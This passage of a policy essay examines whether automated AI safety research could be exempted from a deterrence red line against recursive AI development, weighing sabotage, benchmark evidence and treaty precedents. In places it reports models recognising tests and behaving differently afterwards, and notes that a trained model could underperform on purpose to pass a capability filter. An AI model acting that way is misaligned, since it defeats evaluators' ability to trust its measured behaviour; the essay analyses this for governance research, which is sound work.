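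How large that fear should be depends on how far ahead the winner gets. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence must lead to world domination. They think China is only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. They also expect nuclear powers to be able to protect their forces well enough to strike back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state might need to be many levels of capability ahead of its competitors, not just one, to dominate them.

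If these arguments are right, M is low and a rival can tolerate safety work. But the arguments are least convincing for the activity the red line forbids, because recursive AI development could turn a lead of months into a lead equal to years of ordinary progress.

A developer could also try to lower M by publishing its alignment methods. Rivals could then use them to make their own systems more reliable, so the developer would gain less of an advantage from its safety work. Anthropic has released the code for its 2026 experiments, but it withheld most of METR's evidence about the speed of its research because that evidence could help competitors go faster. Publishing alignment methods would not reduce a lead in chips or capabilities.

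MIRI suggests studying how states could combine threats with credible assurances that they will share the benefits of AI. Sharing income would probably lower M only partly, because a state that fears for its survival also wants limits on its rival's power. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Barnett and Scher list credible non-aggression and the costs and benefits of sharing safety research across borders among the open questions.

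With the invented figures, such assurances and safety research each reduce the expected loss more when combined with the other. Safety work alone lowers the loss from 46 to 41. A perfectly credible promise never to dominate anyone would reduce M to zero and lower the loss to 30, even with no safety work. Together they lower it to 5.

Barnett and Scher warn that even if the United States and China somehow credibly committed not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and build misaligned systems. So the premise that a safety purpose alone would seldom satisfy an adversary is right, but it does not show that an adversary would reject safety research under every arrangement. Research that several states ran jointly could address both the fear of a rival's decisive advantage and the fear of misaligned systems.

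### What sabotage would do to safety research

An attack meant to prevent a loss of control could damage research that makes such a loss less likely. Automated alignment researchers often run on the same chips and models as other AI research, so an attack on a shared data centre would stop both. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it, because the developer can restart a training run or go back to an earlier version. A developer that had lost three months would be tempted to make up the time by shortening its safety tests, particularly if it believed its rival was still working.

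Safety research could suffer even if no attack took place. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a benefit of deterrence that an aggressive state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research and development. They do not discuss which research would be cut. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to shift people and AI systems from safety work to increasing capabilities and defending against adversaries. OpenAI's failure to give its alignment team the computing power it had promised also suggests that companies would not protect safety research from cuts.

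Covert tampering may be worse than an open attack. A saboteur who corrupts an automated alignment researcher could cause it to produce wrong safety findings. Developers already struggle to tell a model's unintended errors from deliberate underperformance. They would also have to consider foreign sabotage, and could trust their own experiments less.

The rival should include this damage in its calculation. After good safety work, the project has an a of 0.05, an m of 0.45 and an expected loss of 41. Suppose sabotage lowers m, the chance of controlled success, to 0.25, but hurried or corrupted safety work raises a, the chance of losing control, to 0.20. The expected loss is then 20 + 20 = 40, so the rival has reduced it by one point at the risk of war.

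Stealing a model's weights would do less damage. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, calls such theft arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. The victim could continue its safety research, and the thief would have less reason to fear domination. But a second developer would then have a powerful model, perhaps without the monitoring and expertise that kept the original under control.

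Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence more broadly and conclude that a lasting system of it could either raise or lower the risk from misaligned AI. It could slow AI development, leaving more time to improve alignment techniques. But it could also lead states to want AI systems that would police their rivals and prevail over them, and such systems have strong incentives to seek power. States would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so the additional effect of deterrence is uncertain.

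Their analysis covers the system as a whole, not how an attack would affect a particular laboratory's safety work. Barnett and Scher leave open more basic questions about sabotage, including which methods would work, whether a state could use them repeatedly and whether they would lead to escalation.

Tabletop exercises give a little evidence of how states might behave. Abecassis reports in MIRI's essay that players representing the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and that both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but calls this a limited sample. If real states did the same, safety researchers would gain some time but have to work under repeated attack.

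The threat of attack also encourages secrecy. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy, which they consider risky, in which the United States would protect its AI projects, promise massive retaliation and make it hard for adversaries to judge how far the work has advanced. A developer that followed this strategy would probably publish less of its safety research, and its rivals would have less reason to tolerate the work.

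## Whether safety research can be told apart from capabilities research

A rival willing to leave automated safety research alone would still have to identify it. It could sort projects by purpose (what the people running them want to achieve), content (the methods, data and software they use) or effect (how the work changes what AI systems can do). These tests can give different answers about the same project, though people often treat them as one.

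Suppose a team wants to stop a model from making claims that its sources don't support. The team has the model write thousands of summaries, checks each one against its source, and trains the model on the accurate ones. This is safety research if judged by its purpose, because a model that invents facts misleads the people overseeing it. The content of the work doesn't show which kind of research it is, since a product team that wanted better summaries would do the same thing. Judged by its effect, the work is capabilities research, because the model is now a better research assistant. Purpose and effect can also disagree in the other direction. If a company makes its chatbot refuse requests for weapons recipes purely to avoid lawsuits, its purpose is commercial, but the result is a safer model that can do nothing new.

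Purpose is the easiest of the three to claim. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes "safety by association", in which people accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. It also attributes misuse of the label to corporate public relations and grant applications. An exemption from sabotage would be a stronger incentive to misuse it than either.

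A rival cares most about a project's effects, because it fears what the finished system can do, whatever the reason for building it. Those effects include both changes to the model the project trains and the methods it gives to other teams. A project can leave its own model no more capable and still give a capabilities team a useful tool.

Some researchers doubt that safety research can be separated from capabilities research. The LessWrong post *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* gives one reason, which is that much safety research depends on frontier models. But studying such a model does not in itself make it more capable.

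### What a capabilities team could reuse

Training from human feedback is the clearest historical case. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to write answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in 2017, partly to convey goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year the company used the method to train ChatGPT. A capabilities team can reuse all of it, because the same software works just as well when the raters are choosing the better computer program.

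Weak-to-strong supervision is even harder to tell apart from capabilities research, because success means that the stronger model gives more correct answers. A capabilities team faces the same problem whenever it has many error-prone labels and few reliable ones, and it could adopt the methods that Anthropic's agents found in April 2026 with little change. A rival would count the result as a gain even if, as defenders could argue, these methods only draw out what a model already knows, because a skill becomes a threat only once someone can get the model to use it.

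Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, includes both reading a model's internal activity and changing it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites detectors trained to read the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, which they do without changing the model. They found signs that the model recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although the model's own text mentioned this in only about 1%.

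Anthropic reports that agents working on sycophancy in its August 2026 study adjusted the model's internal representations as it wrote, which pushed it away from flattery and produced cleaner training examples. A capabilities team could use the same technique to push a model towards careful proofs and then train it on the results. It is hard to estimate how often interpretability helps capabilities research. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their measurements because it had no well-established benchmarks.

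An evaluation does not change the model it tests, so it has no direct effect on capability. Its indirect effect can be large, however, because a good test gives developers a target. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was created in the hope of helping researchers study how experts can get truthful answers from systems that know more than they do. By 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues were using it as half of their measure of general capability in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Tests of misbehaviour are less useful for improving capability, since learning to refuse more harmful requests does not make a model better at physics.

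The software that runs automated researchers is the easiest to repurpose. In the system Chen and colleagues built for the August study, the agents share findings through a forum and a leaderboard. Without the forum, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% in a single trial on sycophancy, which suggests that the agents benefit from this general-purpose coordination.

Little in the system is specific to alignment. A capabilities team could replace the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks, rewrite the instructions and keep everything else, including the controls against cheating. Anthropic has published the code, so teams outside the company might be able to do this too.

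### "Safetywashing" and its successors

In a paper, Ren and colleagues tried to use measurement instead of argument to decide which research counts as safety. Two of them, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, later wrote the main defence of MAIM, so the paper is a useful guide to what supporters of the red line might accept. It defines AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements".

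Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capability and by their safety score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed.

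For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models scored worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
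| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; intended for research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
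| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied tracked capability closely. Benchmarks that test what a model knows about good behaviour tended to track it, while those that test how a model behaves often did not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because small choices can reverse the result.

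Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows why. If a model is right in a share *a* of cases and states confidence *c*, its Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is (*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*), and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, which is worse than the score of about 0.10 for an overconfident model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 0.20.

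A high correlation with capability is not enough to make a benchmark misleading. A reader's comment on *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a LessWrong post about the paper, argues that it depends on how much the score rises with capability. If the weakest model scores 50% and the strongest 51%, with the rest in order of capability between them, the correlation is perfect but developers have hardly any improvement to advertise.

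The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, but later work supports much of it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for their main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with scores on capability benchmarks than with scores on other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The results held for models released before and after October 2024.

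Desai and colleagues also found that refusal was an exception. Refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones were clearly distinct skills, and models that did well at one tended to do badly at the other. That makes refusal easier to separate from general capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, likewise found that strictness about refusals was one of three factors, along with truthfulness and harm that depends on context, that explained most of the differences between 192 models on eight safety benchmarks.

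Benchmarks agree partly because of how researchers score them. In Desai and colleagues' data, two tests that both used an AI judge resembled each other more than two tests of the same concept did. A safety test could therefore have a low correlation with capability tests simply because it used an AI judge and they used exact-match scoring.

Wang and colleagues' study of R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents have done, gives more reason for caution. When they averaged each model's success on the safe and unsafe records, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The correlation was 0.16 when they scored models only on how many safe records they recognised as safe. This second correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models they tested and fell as they added more.

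A correlation can thus depend heavily on the scoring rule and the choice of models. But Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on their developer. Something other than general capability, perhaps the developer's training methods, probably affects how safely a model behaves.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) notes preliminary evidence from several agent benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own. Where this holds, safety research is easier to tell apart from capabilities research, because making the model more capable would not solve the problem.

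### The capability filter and its opposite

To find out whether a project made a model more capable, the developer has to test that model before and after the project. Comparing dozens of different models cannot show this. Ren and colleagues considered asking researchers to hold the model constant in this way but expected them to ignore such a norm, though it would be harder to ignore if developers had to meet it to avoid sabotage.

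Chen and colleagues tested each model before and after training, but only to catch damage. Each trained model answered 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that check whether a model follows instructions exactly. A remedy failed if, on any of the three tests, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. Gains did not count against a remedy, even if it doubled the mathematics score.

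Even as a guard against damage, the filter caught only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten of the main remedies, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed the filter. Knowledge scores stayed level or rose with eight of the ten.

An exemption for safety research would need a filter that rejects capability gains. The developer should have to show that any gain is small, for example by setting a limit of one point and rejecting a remedy unless the whole confidence interval for the change is below that limit. Reversing the rule would not be enough, because a ten-point gain could then be dismissed as noise.

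Detecting a small change in a model's score takes many questions. If the model gets about half of them right, the margin of error for the difference between two independent tests of *n* questions is about 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). With 200 questions, the margin is nearly ten points. Reducing it to one point takes about 19,000 questions, more than the 14,042 in the full MMLU test. Using the same questions in both tests would reduce the number needed. Choosing the most informative questions might also help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough for several individual safety benchmarks, but that is probably too few to detect a one-point change.

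Each new version would also have to be compared with the same starting model. If it were compared only with the version before it, 40 successive remedies could each add half a point and pass, for a total gain of 20 points. The tests should cover programming, long tasks and AI research, and the agents should not see them. To catch remedies that make a model easier to improve, the developer could give the original and the trained model the same short capabilities training and then test both again.

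Such a filter would still miss skills that nobody measured. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies may have harmed abilities outside their three tests. The remedies may also have improved some of those abilities. For example, training a model to stick to the truth under pressure might also make it a tougher negotiator, which a mathematics test would not show.

A few capability tests can miss the effect of narrow training, which can improve a single skill and leave the rest unchanged. A developer might answer that capability scores tend to rise together, and Desai and colleagues did find that benchmarks for knowledge and reasoning ranked models in much the same way. But those models differed in size and in their whole training, not just in one narrow course of it. Wang and colleagues also found that a combined score from MMLU and GPQA had a correlation of only 0.60 with success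 at multi-step customer-service tasks.

Automation makes these gaps more serious because agents can try so many remedies. If some unmeasured skill helps a model do well on a safety benchmark, a search as large as the August one is likely to find remedies that improve that skill, and the filter will let them through.

Reversing the filter also changes the incentive to cheat. A model can easily fake a low score on a difficult mathematics test but not a high one. Under the reversed filter, a developer that wanted its remedy to pass would benefit if the trained model underperformed on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can detect naive attempts to underperform, but a capable model might do so more subtly.

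The filter would also reject some useful safety research, including the project on unsupported claims, because a model that summarises more accurately is more capable. It examines only the trained model, but a capabilities team would use the method. A remedy could pass the filter because it produces no measurable gain in capability, and that team could still learn from it how to train on far fewer examples.

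### Whether automation favours capabilities research

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, mainly because capability gains are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best models solved about 20% of the problems in 2024 and more than 85% by early 2026. Agents can use such scores to decide what to try next, and developers can use them to train better agents. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define, let alone score.

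Alignment scores are also less reliable because a model that recognises a test can behave well during the test and differently afterwards. In one study that Lermen cites, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did. In another, this ability grew predictably with the size of open models. Alignment researchers must also settle conceptual questions, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "fuzzy" for tasks without clear criteria for success, which makes it hard for both people and agents to tell whether they have done them well.

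A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, and can usually recover from a failure and try again. With alignment, the commenter argues, developers have to rely on the judgment of fallible people and might not get a second attempt.

The August study is partial evidence against Lermen's argument, since the agents made progress on all ten faults. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure, and Lermen's argument is mostly about faults they can't. Most of the experiments also used small models, which may be worse at recognising tests. In the experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any remedy that made the model more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible,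 but it depends on being able to measure that awareness.

The best reply is that developers decide what their agents work on. An agent that can improve a coding score can also improve an honesty score, and Carlsmith urges developers to commit the computing power, staff and time to use agents for safety research. How much they would need depends on the size of the asymmetry. Suppose an hour of an agent's work produces one unit of capabilities research or *e* units of safety research. The two fields then advance equally if a share 1/(1 + *e*) of the agents work on safety. That share is two-thirds if agents are half as productive at safety research as at capabilities research, and 91% if they are a tenth as productive. The 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised its alignment team in 2023 would keep the fields level only if agents were at least four times as productive at safety research.

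This reply works for research that agents can do more slowly or at greater cost, but not for questions where nobody can recognise a good answer. On those questions, more agents would only produce more answers that nobody can judge, unless the agents first find the better ways of checking that Carlsmith hopes for.

The asymmetry could also narrow without anyone intending it. If future capabilities research depends on training runs that last for months, its feedback will become slow and expensive, while some alignment experiments will still take minutes on a small model. Chen and colleagues fear instead that feedback will slow down more for alignment research. Feedback could also slow down in both fields, in which case automation would help most with small, quick experiments in either one.

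### Kinds of safety work, from most to least separable

This ranking gives the most weight to effect because a safety purpose is easy to claim and because safety and capabilities research often have the same content.

1. **Testing finished models for misbehaviour.** The model stays as it was, and a capabilities team gains little from a test of blackmail or deception. Tests of difficult knowledge or skill belong much lower, as GPQA shows.

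2. **Interpretability that only reads a model.** This also leaves the model unchanged. It ranks second because an explanation of why a model fails can help a capabilities team correct the failure, and the step from reading a model to steering it is short.

3. **Remedies for specific kinds of misbehaviour.** These change the model, so a developer has to show that they did not also make it more capable. That is most feasible for jailbreaks and sycophancy, where more capable models have not reliably done better, and least feasible for hallucination.

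4. **Training from human feedback.** The result depends on what the raters reward. A developer can tell them to judge only honesty or harmfulness, but people tend to prefer competent answers, and the method works equally well for any preference.

5. **Weak-to-strong supervision and other ways of overseeing stronger models.** Success usually means more correct answers, so progress in safety and progress in capability are largely the same measurement. This research may also be the most important for controlling systems that people can no longer check, which makes its low place a serious problem for any exemption.

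6. **Software that runs automated researchers.** It can serve any of the other five kinds of work, or capabilities research, as soon as someone changes the instructions and the benchmarks. Nothing in the software itself shows which of them it will be doing tomorrow.

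## How a safety exemption could be written

A safety exemption would let AI systems do safety research without people directing them, and rivals would agree not to treat that research as crossing the red line. The MAIM proposal contains no such rule. A drafter could define the exempt work by its declared purpose, a list of permitted activities, or limits on the models and computing power involved. The rule could also require people to approve results before they are used in a new model, or confine the work to a jointly supervised facility.

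The four test cases show what each version would allow. In case A, people direct coding agents; in case B, a few agents experiment on small open models; in case C, agents post-train the next frontier model to behave better; and in case D, a large fleet of agents designs the next model without people. Case A does not cross the red line, so an exemption would help only if a rival disputed that people were in charge. An exemption matters most for case C, because it is unclear whether the red line's definition covers it.

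### Five versions of the rule

The simplest rule would exempt any research that a developer declares to be for safety. It covers cases B and C, and also case D if the developer instructs its fleet to make the next model as safe as possible, so it would permit the activity that the red line exists to prevent. A developer could abuse the rule just by writing "safety" in the project description.

Anthropic has adopted a limit with this structure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Amodei, called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Since the limit depends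 on what the research is aimed at, the newest model can do alignment research from its first day. That could include weak-to-strong experiments, which Anthropic counts as alignment research even though success makes a model more accurate.

Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the law Amodei proposes would set a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, with waits that would total only 84 days. A longer wait would increase that total but would not fix the exemption's wording, because a voluntary commitment lets the company decide what each project is aimed at.

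A list of permitted activities gives a rival something more definite to check. It might allow agents to test finished models for misbehaviour, read a model's internal activity and correct specified faults in small open models. Case B passes if its experiments are on the list. Cases C and D fail unless the drafters add the post-training or design of frontier models. The easiest way to abuse the list is to choose a permitted activity that also makes models more capable. For example, a developer allowed to train models not to make unsupported claims can use that training to build a better research assistant.

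Lists also go out of date, and an automated researcher's job is to find methods that nobody has listed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the advance of AI capabilities. It would restrict larger training runs to a whitelist of training techniques. Inspectors would treat a novel technique as evidence of forbidden research, even if it was a better way to train honesty into a model. Agents could therefore use known safety methods in these runs, but not methods they had invented, until the treaty's technical body approved them.

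Limits on the size of training runs avoid the need to interpret the research. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty measures size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Developers would need no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the treaty would forbid larger ones. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP.

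Case B passes easily. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. If that chip was an Nvidia H100, which performs at most 989 trillion half-precision operations per second, an attempt used no more than 989 × 10¹² × 1,800, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. All 1,601 attempts together would come to about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of what the treaty lets a developer use on a single run without permission. Cases C and D fail because frontier models are too large. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

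These thresholds count only the computing power used for training, not what agents use to plan experiments, write code and analyse results, so any number of agents could work on small models. A safety exemption would need a second limit, on the chips that run the agents. The draft agreement acknowledges that inspectors could much more easily check whether anyone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. It says the inspectors' task is easier for now because the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, which suggests that this assumption is out of date.

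A size limit is also easy to abuse. Exempt agents could use small models to look for more efficient training methods, and the company could give the best methods to the team that builds its next frontier model.

Under a rule based on human approval, agents could do any research, but people would have to approve each result before it entered a new model. Case B passes because nothing in it enters a new model, and case C passes if people approve the agents' proposed changes. Case D fails as described because it involves no people, but a developer could make it pass by hiring an engineer to sign off on the changes, even if that engineer approved 500 of them in four hours, spending about 29 seconds on each.

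Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft requires inspectors representing the United States and China to both be on site and approve the run in writing. This makes a token approval harder to obtain, because a rival's inspector has no motive to approve a run without checking it. But that inspector might reject sound safety work to slow a competitor, and would learn a good deal about the developer's methods even though the draft forbids inspectors from taking data away.

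An exemption could instead depend on where the work happens. Agents could align frontier models only inside a jointly supervised facility that shared its results with every participating state. Case B would have to move there to qualify, which makes little sense for experiments that need one chip. Case C would qualify if it took place inside the facility. Case D would also need the supervising states' agreement, and would then resemble the slow, supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues foresee. Scher and colleagues likewise include a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose.

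The easiest way to abuse a joint facility is to take its results home and use them in a secret project. Sharing results reassures participants that nobody will gain a lead from the facility's work, but it also gives each of them any capability gains that work produces.

| Basis of the exemption | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Cheapest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Exempt if declared as safety work | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if the fleet's instructions are to make the model safe | Call the project safety research |
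| Permitted activities | Exempt for listed tasks | Exempt if listed | Not exempt unless listed | Not exempt unless listed | Choose a listed task that raises capability |
| Limits on models and computing power | Not exempt at the frontier | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Find methods on small models and use them on large ones |
| Human approval | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if people approve the results | Not exempt without a signature | Approve everything unread |
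| Joint facility | Exempt only inside | Exempt only inside | Exempt only inside | Exempt inside if the supervising states agree | Use the shared results in a secret project |

None of these rules works well for every case, but drafters could combine them. A size limit, with a cap on the chips that run the agents, suits case B. For case C, approval by a rival's inspector or a joint facility would give other states some protection against a developer that approves its own work. Case D should be allowed only in a joint facility, if at all. A declaration of purpose is still useful because inspectors can compare it with what they find.

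### What existing proposals say about safety research

The MIRI draft comes closest to a written exemption. Its article on training allows the head of the technical body to authorise "specific carveouts" for safe activities, and names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A training run with such a carve-out could even exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China vetoed it. But safety evaluations only test models, and the article does not mention research on making models safer, whether by people or by AI systems.

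A separate article restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It encourages work on specific applications such as drug discovery. Alignment research appears in neither category. A study of why models lie would presumably stay legal, while a post-training method that made models much more capable would not, even if a safety team invented it. The treaty also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a developer could not use its good intentions as a defence.

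Another provision could apply to the automated researchers themselves. The technical body may review models that developers train within the limits, and the commentary suggests examining the training data to make sure nobody is preparing an AI for dangerous tasks, such as automating AI research. Reviewers would struggle to distinguish an AI trained to do alignment research from one trained to do AI research in general.

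Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a cap on computing power would fail without such restrictions, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, would match today's run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 4.2 years (3⁴·² ≈ 100). Progress can also come in sudden jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start.

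*Why a research ban?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument and includes a guess that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people. It does not discuss an exemption for safety research.

The argument from better algorithms is a strong objection to a rule based on purpose, because a more efficient training method shortens the 4.2 years even if its developers only wanted to make models safer. It is a much weaker objection to exempting tests of finished models, because those tests do not change how anyone trains models.

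Scher and colleagues consider whether AI could finish the necessary alignment research fast enough for a short pause to be enough. They accept that this might work if developers had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are today, but they call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. They also doubt that anyone could be confident of getting honest work from either.

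These are good reasons not to count on automated research to end a halt early, but they do not settle whether agents should help with alignment during a halt, when people would have years to check the results. The staged plan that accompanies the treaty includes alignment research among the uses of the halt, but does not specify whether AI may do any of it.

The shorter public statements leave the question open too. On 24 September 2026, AI Safety Connect, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) and The Future Society urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They asked governments to base a common, independently verified threshold on the companies' own limits. They also wanted an independent authority to make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems that only the developer's staff use. Their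 statement does not mention safety research done by AI, although making recursive self-improvement safe would require safety research.

Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, wanted the limit to last "until the research to make it safe has been done". This wording assumes that safety research will take place but does not specify who may do it. By November the institute had taken a harder line. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, who wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement at once and push for laws that would also bind its competitors. The institute did not propose an exemption for safety research.

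The heads of state and government did not mention AI-run research or an exemption. In their call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, they ask for mandatory testing before companies deploy their models and for evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also insist that AI remain "under human direction, oversight and control". A strict reader could take that phrase to rule out all undirected research, but the leaders were writing about AI in general. If governments turned any of these statements into law without adding to them, regulators and judges would have to decide whether case C counted as self-improvement.

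### Two treaties that made room for a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Vaccine researchers need dangerous germs, so a complete ban would have stopped valuable medical work. The convention did not create a body to carry out inspections.

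The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

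The peaceful-purposes clause gave the laboratories a lawful explanation for their germ stocks, equipment and staff, and foreign governments had no right to inspect them. The clause did not cause these violations, since a government willing to break this treaty would probably have broken a stricter one. But an exemption based on purpose would give an AI laboratory a similar lawful explanation for prohibited work.

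The comparison is imperfect, partly because quantity can reveal a weapons programme. Developing a vaccine doesn't require tonnes of anthrax, but a safety team and a capabilities team may both need a large data centre. Good faith also counts for more in biology, because successful vaccine research produces a vaccine, while successful alignment research may also make a model more capable. The Soviet programme ran for nearly two decades after the convention was signed without giving Moscow a decisive advantage, so other states still had time to respond when they discovered it. They might not have that long if an AI project could make years of progress in months.

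The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, took a different approach to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and release natural gas. Because an explosive that can dig a canal can also serve as a bomb, the treaty banned states without nuclear weapons from building either. Article V promised those states the benefits of peaceful explosions, under international observation, while the nuclear powers kept control of the devices. A joint facility for AI research would similarly confine the dangerous work to supervised parties and share the benefits.

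The promised service never came into use. India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. That year the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons. Two years later they agreed on the same cap for individual peaceful explosions, because either side could otherwise have tested a bigger weapon under a peaceful label. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbade all nuclear explosions regardless of purpose, though it has not entered into force. China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but settled for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider them.

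Giving up peaceful nuclear explosions was a small loss, because they had proved impractical and contaminated much of what they were supposed to release or build. Giving up automated alignment research might be a great loss if people need it to keep control of later AI systems. Verification also differs, because seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from another continent, while an experiment on a model produces no comparable signal.

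The nuclear precedent is most useful where the peaceful tool and the dangerous one are identical. Negotiators could not separate an explosive for digging canals from a weapon, so they limited the explosion itself. Software that runs automated researchers presents the same difficulty because it works equally well for alignment and capabilities research. Tests of finished models for deception do not present this difficulty, so a purpose-based exception would be much safer for them than for the software.

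### Whether to exempt safety research at all

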